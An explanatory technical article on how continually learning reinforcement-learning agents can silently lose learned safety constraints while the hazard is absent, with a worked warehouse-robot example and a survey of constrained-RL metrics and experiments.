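# Detecting unnoticed forgetting of safety constraints in agents that keep learning

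## How an agent can lose a safety constraint without any sign

Latent forgetting is the loss of a learned safety behaviour while nothing requires it. An agent, a program that chooses actions and learns from their results, first learns to avoid a hazard. It then trains on other tasks where the hazard never appears, and this training erodes the avoidance behaviour. The loss causes no accidents while the hazard is absent, so the agent's safety record stays clean until the hazard returns.

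The problem lies between safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that pursue a goal within safety limits, and continual reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn a series of tasks and must retain what they learned earlier. Most safe methods assume a fixed environment, and most continual methods aim to preserve performance, not safety. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, call the overlap comparatively unexplored. Their motivating example is a Mars rover that has to adapt to unfamiliar terrain and worn parts without tipping over, and should not need to relearn terrain it has crossed before.

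### Policies, costs and constraints

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent is trained to maximize this reward over time. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish.

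The environment gives the agent a cost, separate from reward, when it does something unsafe. The safety constraint is that the expected total cost per episode must not exceed a set cost limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard framework for such problems, the constrained Markov decision process, which it traces to Altman's 1999 work. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost, and d the cost limit. The task is to find the policy with the largest J_R(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. Both totals usually discount later steps, so a future cost counts for less than an immediate one.

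The limit applies to an average, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that meeting a budget on average does not guarantee that any individual run is safe.

Two families of algorithms are common in this literature. Lagrangian methods multiply the cost by an adjustable penalty and subtract the result from the reward, raising the penalty while the measured cost exceeds the limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), Achiam and colleagues' method, takes only small steps whose predicted cost stays within the limit.

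### What an agent that keeps learning has to satisfy

A continual learner works through a sequence of tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with its own dynamics, rewards, costs and limits. Suppose it is now training on task t. Coursey and colleagues require its policy to earn as much reward as possible on task t, while still earning, on each earlier task, nearly as much as the best policy it found there. They add a safety condition:

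J_C,k(π) ≤ d_k for every task k = 1, …, t

Here J_C,k(π) is the expected total cost that the current policy π would incur on task k, from whatever state it starts, and d_k is the cost limit for that task. If a task has several kinds of cost, the inequality must hold for each. The condition also covers tasks the agent left long ago and may never see again.

In the algorithm that Coursey and colleagues set out, the store of experience is empty at the start of each task and fills only with steps from that task. So although the agent has t inequalities to satisfy, the incoming data bear directly on only one of them. The definition also makes some simplifying assumptions: tasks change abruptly, the agent knows when they change, and the constraints are soft, so an occasional violation is tolerable if they hold on average. Under hard constraints, they note, it would become essential never to forget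 safety-critical behaviour.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) sets a stricter requirement that doesn't rely on averages. It labels an action unsafe in a given state if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one available action there is unsafe. After the agent has adapted to a new task, its most probable action must still be safe in every safety-critical state of the old task, including states it rarely visits. Applying this rule requires a list of the unsafe actions, which is easy to make in a small grid world and much harder on a factory floor. Anisimov and colleagues also note that CPO and related methods provide guarantees for one task at a time and do not address what happens when the policy moves on to another.

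An agent can lose a safety constraint through catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) describe this as the abrupt loss of what a network learned on one task while it trains on the next, which happens because the new training changes weights that mattered for the first task. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), pulls each weight toward its old value, more strongly for the weights that mattered more. Another remedy is to store past experience in a replay buffer and mix it into later training.

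### A warehouse robot

An agent can come to fail the safety condition while its record looks excellent. Suppose a robot carries goods through a warehouse. In task A, 10% of episodes have one person walking the aisles and the rest have none. The robot incurs a cost of 1 if it fails to slow down for the person, and the operator sets the cost limit at 0.01 per episode. Tasks B, C and D take place in closed sections where nobody walks.

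The person in the aisle is the hazard: a situation in which an agent without the learned caution would break the constraint. Each occasion on which the robot meets a person is an encounter. The conditional violation probability is the chance that the agent breaks the constraint given that it meets the hazard, which here means the chance that the robot fails to slow. The rate that an operator can observe is a product:

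violations per episode = chance of an encounter × conditional violation probability

Suppose the conditional violation probability is 1% at the end of task A and then rises to 5%, 20% and 60% over the three tasks without people.

| Moment | Chance of an encounter | Conditional violation probability | Observed violations per episode | Violations per episode with people present as in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
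| End of A | 10% | 1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| End of B | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0.005 |
| End of C | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0.02 |
| End of D | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0.06 |
| Return to A | 10% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The observed violation rate falls from 0.001 to zero when task B begins, so the robot appears to get safer. Its expected cost on task A passes the limit of 0.01 during task C, and from then on the policy fails the condition set by Coursey and colleagues. The operator learns of this only when people return and the violation rate is sixty times the original. The rise in the conditional violation probability during tasks B, C and D is latent forgetting in the exact sense, because the robot encounters no people in that period and so no violation reveals the rise.

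A low violation rate may mean that the robot rarely meets people or that it usually slows for them. The robot's own habits affect how often it meets people, since one that routes around busy aisles meets fewer of them whether or not it would slow. Whether the robot satisfies the constraint also depends on the limit the operator chooses. If the operator had allowed 0.1 violations per episode, the final rate of 0.06 would satisfy the constraint, and a robot that ignores more than half the people it meets would still count as safe on average.

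### Why behaviour changes in states that training never visits

After each batch of experience, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to improve the objective on that batch, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. A state that is absent from the batch contributes nothing to the gradient, so nothing in the update preserves the agent's behaviour in that state. That behaviour can still change, because it depends on weights that the algorithm keeps adjusting for other states.

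A policy with a single neuron is enough to show this. Let the probability that the robot slows down be sigmoid(w·x), where x is a pair of inputs, w is a pair of weights, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first input is always 1, and the second is 1 if a person is in the aisle and 0 if not, so x is (1,1) with a person and (1,0) without. At the end of task A, the weights are (2,2). The robot then slows down with probability sigmoid(4) = 0.98 when a person is present and sigmoid(2) = 0.88 when the aisle is empty, so it is safe but slows down more than it needs to.

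Tasks B, C and D reward speed, and every input is (1,0). The gradient for each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the second weight has a gradient of zero and doesn't change. Training lowers the first weight from 2 to −3. The chance of slowing in an empty aisle falls from 0.88 to 0.05, which earns the robot more reward. The chance of slowing for a person also falls, from 0.98 to sigmoid(−1) = 0.27. The second weight is the only one that responds to people, so an engineer who inspected it alone would find it intact.

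The decline is also uneven. By the time the first weight has dropped to 0, the chance of slowing in an empty aisle has fallen to 0.5, but the chance of slowing for a person is still 0.88, and most of its decline comes later. If the deployed robot always takes its more probable action, its behaviour changes even more sharply, because it slows for every person until the first weight falls below −2 and for no one after that.

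The agent has enough capacity to learn both behaviors. Weights of (−3, 7) would give 0.05 in empty aisles and 0.98 for people, which is what the operator wants. But reaching them requires changing the second weight, and only inputs with a person in them can do that. Kirkpatrick and colleagues similarly note that large networks don't forget when training interleaves data from all the tasks, because the algorithm can fit the weights to all of them jointly.

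Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the general form of the argument. They study churn, the change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch. When an update on a visited state s moves the weights a little, the output at an unvisited state u changes by approximately

(gradient at u · gradient at s) × push at s

where the push is the strength of the training signal at s, and the bracket measures how far the two states depend on the same weights in the same way. For the single neuron, take the output to be w·x, the score before the sigmoid. Its gradient is simply the input, and the overlap is (1,1)·(1,0) = 1. The score for a person must therefore fall by exactly as much as the score for an empty aisle, and it does: from 4 to −1 in one case, from 2 to −3 in the other. Had the designer coded a person as (0,1),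 the overlap would be zero and training in empty aisles would leave the caution alone. Overlap can even help. If task B carried fragile goods and rewarded slow driving, the first weight would rise, and the robot would become more careful around people it never met.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) give a very similar example in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. In their game, an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. The chance of stepping right is a sigmoid of one weight times an observation, plus a bias that is the same in both phases. The observation is −c on the way out and c on the way back. They first trained the agent on the walk home and then put it at the start of the whole game. Where the pre-trained policy relied mainly on the bias, learning to walk right destroyed the ability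 to walk left. Forgetting was worse when c was smaller, which encouraged reliance on the bias, and when the apple was farther away, which made early training less likely to reach the second phase. The lost behaviour here is a skill and not a safety constraint, but the same arithmetic would apply to a constraint. Wołczyk and colleagues add that nobody can analyse a deep network weight by weight in this way, so the evidence for interference there has to come from experiments.

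A flat reward curve after an agent has mastered its new task is not evidence that its policy has stopped changing. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in agents built on deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn a value for each action and take the best, the preferred action changed in about 10% of states at each update. In the game Pong, the figure was still about 5% late in training, when performance had stopped improving and was arguably optimal. Many of these changes presumably reverse each other, so churn is not the same as steady forgetting.

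### Why the usual safety methods do not prevent it

Even an algorithm with an explicit safety constraint has no means of preserving caution during a task without encounters. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the ideal penalty in a Lagrangian method for a fixed policy. The penalty goes to its maximum if average cost is above the limit and to zero if it is below. In tasks B, C and D the average cost is zero, so the safety term drops out. Yu and colleagues also propose a smoother rule that can switch the penalty on before the average reaches the limit, if the average plus a weighted mean of the costs in the current batch exceeds the limit. Without encounters both quantities are zero, so the penalty stays off under this rule too. An operator could instead fix the penalty at a high value, but it would then multiply a cost of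 zero.

CPO has the same problem for a different reason. It checks the predicted cost of each update on states sampled from the current policy, so if no action in those states incurs a cost, every candidate update passes. CPO also limits how far the policy can move in one step, but it averages that movement over the same states. If no people appear in them, the limit does not register even a large change in how the agent would respond to people.

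EWC does carry over a copy of the old weights from earlier tasks, along with a score for the importance of each weight. How well these scores reflect the hazard depends on the data used to compute them. Coursey and colleagues use the last episode of each task. In the warehouse, nine out of ten final episodes would contain no person, and scores computed from those episodes would protect the weights that mattered for driving through empty aisles.

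Replay buffers keep actual experience for a time. Suppose each warehouse task lasts 10,000 episodes, and people appear only in 1,000 episodes of task A. A buffer that holds the latest 10,000 episodes contains no people by the end of task B. A buffer that keeps everything still has all 1,000 episodes at the end of task D, but their share of the data has fallen from 10% to 2.5% and continues to shrink. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argued that when an agent learns to avoid catastrophic states, those states disappear from its training data, however the algorithm samples past experience, and nothing then stops the policy from drifting back towards them.

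In their case, an agent that drifts back into a catastrophe in the same environment has an accident, receives the penalty and relearns, so forgetting shows up as a recurring cycle of mistakes. The warehouse robot, however, encounters no people during tasks B, C and D, so its policy can keep changing throughout those tasks without any correction.

### Changed hazards and unexpressed caution

A violation after a long quiet period does not by itself establish latent forgetting, since the hazard may have changed while the agent stayed the same. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, surveys methods for this situation and warns that constraints suited to the original environment can become ineffective or unsafe in a new one. If people return to the warehouse on electric scooters, slowing down as the robot learned to do in task A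 may no longer be enough. The survey leaves out catastrophic forgetting as a separate topic, which is sensible because restoring the old behaviour would fix forgetting, but a changed hazard requires the agent to learn a new behaviour.

Comparing the current model with a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier in training, can distinguish forgetting from a change in the hazard. If the checkpoint from the end of task A slows for people on foot and the current model does not, the current model has forgotten. If both slow for people on foot but hit scooters, the hazard has changed. Both can also happen at once, and a test with only scooters would then fail to separate them.

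An agent can also remain able to follow a safety constraint but fail to apply it. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a case of this in agents built on language models, without any training involved. The same agent carries out matched versions of a task. It completes the task safely when the current instructions state the constraint, but unsafely when the constraint, which still applies, appears only in the earlier history of the interaction. The weights are identical in both runs, so a change in weights cannot explain the difference.

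The term "catastrophic forgetting" can be confusing here. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) uses it for cases in which an agent stops enforcing an instruction such as "use main branch" because the instruction is no longer in the active context, the text the model is working from at that moment. Restating the instruction may well fix this. A reminder is less certain to repair a policy whose weights have changed, but it might in some models, so a single test with a reminder does not settle which failure has occurred. Testing the old and new checkpoints, each with and without the reminder, gives a firmer answer.

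The robot can also retain its caution without expressing it. If it has the good weights of (−3, 7) and dirt on the camera lens hides a person, the input changes from (1,1) to (1,0) and the chance of slowing falls from 0.98 to 0.05. The weights haven't changed, so cleaning the lens restores the chance to 0.98.

Shielding, in which a separate filter overrides unsafe actions as the agent attempts them, can make an agent look cautious after its policy has lost that caution. Anisimov and colleagues point out that shielding can keep an agent safe even after unrestricted retraining, but that it may mask the forgetting of safe behaviour without preventing it. If the warehouse robot has such a filter, people can return to the aisles and the violation rate can stay near zero even though the policy alone would fail to slow for 60% of them. To find out what the policy has retained, an operator has to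 count the overrides or test the robot in simulation with the filter off.

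## What the operating record can and cannot show

Most operators already log the state at each step, the agent's action, and the reward and cost that followed. This log is direct evidence of how well the constraint holds while the hazard is present, but entries recorded while the hazard is absent may contain no evidence either way about whether the agent has kept its caution, and adding more such entries doesn't help.

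### Two policies with identical logs

The probability of any run of a task is the chance of the starting state multiplied, at each step, by the chance that the policy picks the action and the chance that the action leads to the next state. If two policies give every action the same probability in every state that the current task can reach, each possible log has the same probability under both. Anything an analyst computes from the log, from a count of violations to the output of an elaborate anomaly detector, therefore has the same distribution under both policies. Yet in states that the task never reaches, one policy may respect the old constraint while the other breaks it.

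A lemma in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) expresses this as an equation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical:

divergence between the logs = expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of the divergence between the policies' action probabilities at the state visited

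The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both policies, and states the agent never visits add nothing to the sum. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves a converse: if two policies produce the same frequencies of states and actions, they visit the same states and act identically there. An unlimited log therefore determines the policy in the states the agent visits but does not constrain it elsewhere.

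*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a paper on evaluating robot-control models, gives a simple example. At each step, a number x grows by 10% and the policy adds a correction. The run fails if x reaches 1 or −1. The good policy always adds −0.6x, which halves x. The bad policy adds the same correction when x is within 0.5 of zero and does nothing otherwise. If every run starts within 0.5 of zero, x never leaves that range and the two policies produce the same data. If starting values are spread uniformly between −0.95 and 0.95, the good policy always succeeds and the bad one succeeds about 53% of the time.

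Those policies are fixed, but the argument also works for agents that are still learning. Suppose one copy of the one-neuron warehouse robot finishes task A with weights (2,2), as before, and another finishes with (2,7), so it slows for people with probability 0.9999. In the tasks that follow, nobody is in the aisles, so the second weight affects neither the robots' behaviour nor their training, and the first weight falls to −3 in both. The two robots' logs, including their training logs, therefore have the same distribution throughout those tasks. At the end, the first robot slows for 27% of people and the second for 98%. An operator who gave even odds to the two sets of weights at the start of task B should still give even odds after 30,000 episodes.

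This conclusion depends on the two policies agreeing exactly in the reachable states. Real policies seldom do, and the training that erodes caution usually also changes ordinary driving. An operator who had watched many robots lose their caution might learn which changes in ordinary driving tend to accompany the loss. But learning this would require tests with people present, and it would not help distinguish a pair of robots like the two above.

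*Position* (2026) argues for testing how agents behave as well as whether they succeed. In its terms, a metric does not identify a property if two policies can score the same on the metric but differ in the property. It proposes analysing the agent's trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions. This helps when a summary score has discarded information, as when two robots both have zero violations but one brakes much later. It doesn't help when the two policies' trajectories have the same distribution, unless the analyst obtains trajectories from other states.

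### Partial encounters and near misses

Suppose the operator needs to tell whether a robot fails to slow for 1% of people or for 60%. A few encounters with people are enough to favour one rate over the other. Each failure to slow multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% rate by 60, and each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% rate by about 2.5. Even a million episodes in an empty aisle leave the odds unchanged if the robot would drive the same way there at either rate.

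Near misses can also provide evidence. The robot may slow a little when people walk behind a fence beside the section where it works, and a gradual loss of that response could show up in its speed before anyone is at risk. In driving, the usual graded measures are the gap to other cars and the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide at their present speeds. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses both to judge how dangerous a proposed action is.

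A graded measure can be a poor guide to violations, though, especially after averaging. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, trained a simulated car to merge onto a highway while the density and aggressiveness of the traffic and the noise in the sensors changed. An unconstrained agent averaged 165.10 violations and a clearance score of 1,857. An agent with adaptive constraints averaged 1.55 violations, less than a hundredth as many, but its clearance score was only 3% higher, at 1,913. An agent with fixed constraints had the highest clearance score, 2,024, but three times as many violations as the adaptive agent. A car can keep a generous distance most of the time and still cut in dangerously at a few moments, which averaging can hide.

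An operator with access to the weights can check more directly by feeding the policy stored images of people and observing its response. That evidence comes from querying the model rather than from its operating record.

### Lifetime cumulative violation

Once violations do occur, the operator has to decide how to add them up. In a survey of this field, Tomashevskiy argues that a deployed agent should remain safe for its whole lifetime, including the time it needs to adjust to a change. A suitable total is the lifetime cumulative violation:

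sum over all episodes of max(0, cost − limit)

The signed sum adds up cost − limit without taking the maximum, so an episode below the limit offsets an episode above it. Suppose the limit is 25 and three episodes cost 10, 10 and 55. The differences are −15, −15 and +30, so the signed sum is 0, but the lifetime cumulative violation is 30.

Much of the theory of constrained learning concerns the signed sum of constraint violations, in which safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that all the guarantees then known for primal-dual algorithms, which adjust policy and penalty together, allowed this cancellation. An algorithm could be unsafe in every second episode and still have a signed total of zero. They object that driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall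 in the previous one.

They also showed that it happens in practice. In a small random environment with five states and five actions, the standard algorithm swung back and forth across the limit for as long as they ran it. It did better than their own algorithm, which damps the swings, when judged by the signed sum, but worse when judged by the sum of positive parts. Changing the learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller.

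Unlike a signed sum, the positive-part sum also bounds the number of bad episodes. If the total is V, at most V/ε episodes exceeded the limit by ε or more.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) had earlier proved, in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, that a related algorithm's total violation grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, counting only breaches, so that safe episodes cannot offset them. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) report the strongest recent result in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Their algorithm starts with a stricter limit than the real one and loosens it toward the real limit as it learns. Its total violation, counted the same way, stays almost constant however long it runs. They give automated anaesthesia as an example of where this matters, because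 a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm.

But Zuo and colleagues assume that the environment's probabilities never change, and in continual learning they do. Guarantees are weaker when constraints can change from round to round. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) notes that existing methods for that setting typically control only the signed sum of violations, in which safe rounds can cancel out unsafe ones. For example, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds the positive-part sum, which doesn't allow cancellation, when the constraints follow a fixed distribution, but only the signed sum when they change arbitrarily.

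Cancellation can also occur within an episode, because a cost limit usually applies to the episode's total. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by taking the positive part of the violation at each step, so safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones.

Another choice is between expected and realised cost. The theoretical papers mostly compare the limit with a policy's expected cost, but an operator can't observe that and has only the realised costs in the log. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, note that taking the positive part of realised costs gives a total at least as large, and is therefore a stricter constraint. At the end of task A, for example, the warehouse robot's expected cost is 0.001 per episode, well under the limit of 0.01, so the excess calculated from expected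 cost is zero. But each episode in which the robot fails to slow for someone has a realised cost of 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.99.

The table below uses realised costs. Each stage of the robot's life lasts 10,000 episodes, and the robot relearns nothing when people return.

| Stage | Encounters | Violations | Violations per encounter | Lifetime cumulative violation so far | Signed sum so far |
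|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 9.9 | −90 |
| Tasks B, C and D | 0 | 0 | unknown | 9.9 | −390 |
| Return to A | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 603.9 | +110 |

The lifetime cumulative violation stays flat for 30,000 episodes and then jumps as soon as the damage begins, with no earlier warning. The signed sum is misleading here, because the quiet stages push it so far below zero that it stays negative for the first 7,800 episodes after people return. By then, the robot has failed to slow for about 470 people.

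Even so, the 610 failures in the table are the actual harm, and we can count them only from the operating record. A test estimates what the policy would do in a chosen situation. The record also reflects everything else that affects the outcome, such as how often people walk through the aisles, whether they step aside, and whether a safety filter intervenes. Eventually, the record can also be used to check the test. If a test had put the robot's failure rate at 5% and the record then showed 60%, something would be wrong with the test.

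### Violations per encounter

Dividing violations by encounters distinguishes a robot that slows for people from one that rarely meets them, but only if the operator also reports the number of encounters. No violations in 2 encounters and no violations in 1,000 both give a rate of zero. A robot that fails to slow for 60% of people would have a 16% chance of no violations in 2 encounters, and effectively no chance of none in 1,000.

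With no encounters, the rate is zero divided by zero. Monitoring software may well display this as 0%, the best possible score, when the correct entry is "unknown". The 1% measured at the end of task A is still worth displaying next to it, with its date, as the last known value.

The count of encounters should also come from a source independent of the agent. If the warehouse robot logs an encounter only when its own camera detects a person, a dirty lens keeps both the encounter and the violation out of the log, and the robot's violation rate still looks normal. Door sensors or overhead cameras would still register the person.

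### Rolling rates and runs of unsafe steps

A lifetime average reacts slowly after a long quiet period. In the warehouse, the average number of violations per episode passes the limit of 0.01 only 7,800 episodes after people return. The signed sum passes zero at the same time, because the two tests are equivalent. A rolling rate, which averages over only a recent window, reacts much faster. With a window of 1,000 episodes, it passes 0.01 at the eleventh violation, roughly 180 episodes after the return, but by then the robot has failed to slow for eleven people.

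In the adjustment-speed study, Tomashevskiy reports the highest accident rate in any window of 1,000 steps, along with the average rates in the first 1,000 steps after each change in traffic conditions and in steps 3,000 to 5,000 after it. These measures are sensible because an average over the whole run can hide a short burst of accidents. In the main experiment, however, conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the early and late windows each contained hundreds of further changes. The baseline agent's early and late rates were almost the same, 0.0690 and 0.0698, as one would expect if both windows covered a similar mix of conditions. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows do not isolate recovery from a single change.

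The published figures are also inconsistent. The early rate is an average over windows of 1,000 steps, so it can't exceed the peak, which is the highest rate in any such window. But for the agent that used only an adjusted reward, the early rate is 0.0560 and the peak is 0.0415. The agent that used only a shield has the same problem. Either the calculation differs from the stated definition or some of the numbers are wrong, so comparisons between the two measures are unreliable.

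Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, look at how long violations last. Two of their example paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the forbidden zone for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), distinguishes them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a part of the agent's training, such as the first third.
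2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. In each batch of episodes, keep the largest of these fractions.
4. Across batches, keep only the highest values, for example the top tenth.
5. Average them.

EMCC could help an operator diagnose a failure after people return to the warehouse, since a robot that brakes late would have shorter runs of unsafe steps than one that never brakes. But a low EMCC does not mean the agent is cautious. In one of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, a Lagrangian agent learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone. Its final cost was 9.39 against a limit of 5, yet it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last third of training because it crossed the zone quickly. EMCC is also zero for every agent when nothing in the environment can cause a cost.

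### What a falling multiplier means

In Lagrangian methods, an operator might also watch the multiplier that sets the strength of the safety penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned weight on constraint violations, which can fall when the policy has become safely conservative. An operator could therefore mistake a falling multiplier for proof that the agent has mastered the constraint.

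The usual update rule is

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (cost − limit))

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the multiplier is then its starting value plus a scaled running total of signed violations, as long as it stays above zero. The multiplier therefore has the same weakness as the signed sum. It falls whenever cost is below the limit, whether the agent is avoiding the hazard or the hazard is absent. A falling multiplier is evidence of caution only if the agent encountered the hazard often while the multiplier fell.

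Suppose the warehouse robot starts task B with a multiplier of 1 and a step size of 0.01. With no costs, the multiplier falls by 0.0001 per episode and reaches zero at the end of task B, whether or not the robot has kept its caution. When people return, a robot that fails to slow for 60% of them raises the multiplier by about 0.0005 per episode. If the robot relearned nothing, the multiplier would take 2,000 episodes and about 120 violations to get back to 1. The low multiplier does mean that the penalty will start out weak if the hazard comes back.

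This delay is a general property of the method. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified the usual update as integral control, which responds to accumulated past error, and found that the multiplier's swings lagged a quarter of a cycle behind those in cost. They made the penalty respond sooner by adding terms for the current error and its rate of change. Pandit and colleagues instead calculate the penalty from scratch each round, using current estimates of cost. In their experiment with a simulated quadrotor, the methods that accumulated past errors took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of their total violation occurred before they settled. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. A quicker penalty would reduce the harm after a hazard returns, provided that the cost estimates had not been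 forgotten as well, but it would not reveal the forgetting beforehand.

### Violation counts in studies of changing environments

In the merging study, Tomashevskiy uses the violation count as the main measure of safety. The count works well for comparing the three agents because every run includes other cars, so every agent faces the hazard throughout. For the same reason, it can't be used to detect latent forgetting, which requires a period when there is no traffic to avoid. The adaptive agent also has a safety layer that replaces inadmissible actions, so its count measures the policy and the layer together.

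The adaptive method also keeps a running safety budget, which can loosen the limit during long quiet periods. The budget starts at the total cost allowed over the agent's lifetime, and each cost reduces it. In the simplest version that Tomashevskiy describes, the cost allowed at each step is the remaining budget divided by the remaining number of steps. If the same rule is applied to the warehouse robot by episode, with a budget of 500 for 50,000 episodes, the allowance starts at 0.01 per episode. The robot incurs a cost of 10 in task A and none in tasks B, C and D, so when people return it has 490 left for 10,000 episodes, or 0.049 per episode. The limit is then almost five times looser, just as the hazard comes back. The version that Tomashevskiy tested lowers the allowance when it forecasts riskier conditions, which would offset some of this. Giving each stage its own budget, with no carry-over,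 would remove the problem.

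## What experiments with reinforcement-learning agents have measured

Experimenters can do things an operator usually can't, such as switching off an agent's learning, giving it an old task again, or reading the probability of a dangerous action straight from its network. Two kinds of experiment are relevant to the loss of caution. In the first, the agent stays in one environment and stops meeting the hazard because it has learned to avoid it. In the second, the environment keeps changing and earlier tasks return. In the warehouse robot's case, the hazard is removed for a while and then put back. Neither kind of experiment does this, so both give only indirect evidence about latent forgetting.

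### Agents that learn to avoid a hazard and then relapse

Lipton and colleagues (2016, revised 2018) built a game, Adventure Seeker, to make an agent relapse into a mistake it had learned to avoid. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward each turn equals the player's height, so rewards are highest near the top, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. A player can solve the game by moving right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN agent soon learned a good policy and stopped falling, but with more training it began moving right from every position.

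The same thing happened less dramatically in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN agent settled into a constant rate of failure.

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the chance that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the value the agent learns for the state. Half the fear model's training examples come from a store of dangerous states that is never emptied. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

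These results fit the explanation that caution fades once catastrophes drop out of the training data, but don't establish it. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when updating an ordinary DQN agent, which should have helped if missing data were the whole problem, but the agent did no better. Besides retaining information about catastrophes, the fear model penalises the states that lead up to them. Penalising those earlier states seems to have mattered, since in the Cart-Pole runs with many failures, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole.

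*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (Ferguson and Law, 2018) describes a similar problem with a simulated car that had to reach a target without hitting the walls or a randomly moving vehicle. The car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, and Ferguson and Law suspected catastrophic forgetting. They saved the starting position of each episode that ended badly and began some later episodes from those positions. The car then drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

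Forgetting is only one possible reason for those crashes. The car's position readings contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, in an arena one unit wide, and its steering and throttle responded differently in each episode. Even an agent that had forgotten nothing would sometimes crash under these conditions. Average reward is also a poor measure of the remedy. A crash scored −1 and reaching the target scored +1, so a more cautious car that avoided one crash but missed one target would earn the same total as before.

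*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) reports that keeping hazardous experience helped. Agents had to cross a grid with spikes that carried a negative reward. They learned to do this early but lost the skill with further training, both with ordinary replay and with a version that favours surprising experience. The study's hypothesis is that the replay buffer filled up with paths that avoided the spikes, and the agent overfitted to them. Storing experience at the spikes in a separate table, where new data could not push it out, led to better behaviour.

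### A test with learning switched off

A relapse could come from the agent's random exploration rather than from a change in what it has learned. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) separated these causes in the game Pong. It defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. A network trained on a person's interventions blocked every attempt, and the agent received a penalty each time. The experimenters could count attempted catastrophes without letting any happen, much as an operator can count the overrides of a safety filter.

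They ran the trained agent with learning on and off. The agent either sampled actions from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable action. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
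| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

With random choice, switching off learning removed about three quarters of the attempted catastrophes. The second row is more informative, because an agent that always takes its most probable action can attempt a catastrophe only if the catastrophic action is its first choice. This never happened with learning off but happened about once in every 13 episodes with learning on, so the updates must have repeatedly turned a safe first choice into a dangerous one.

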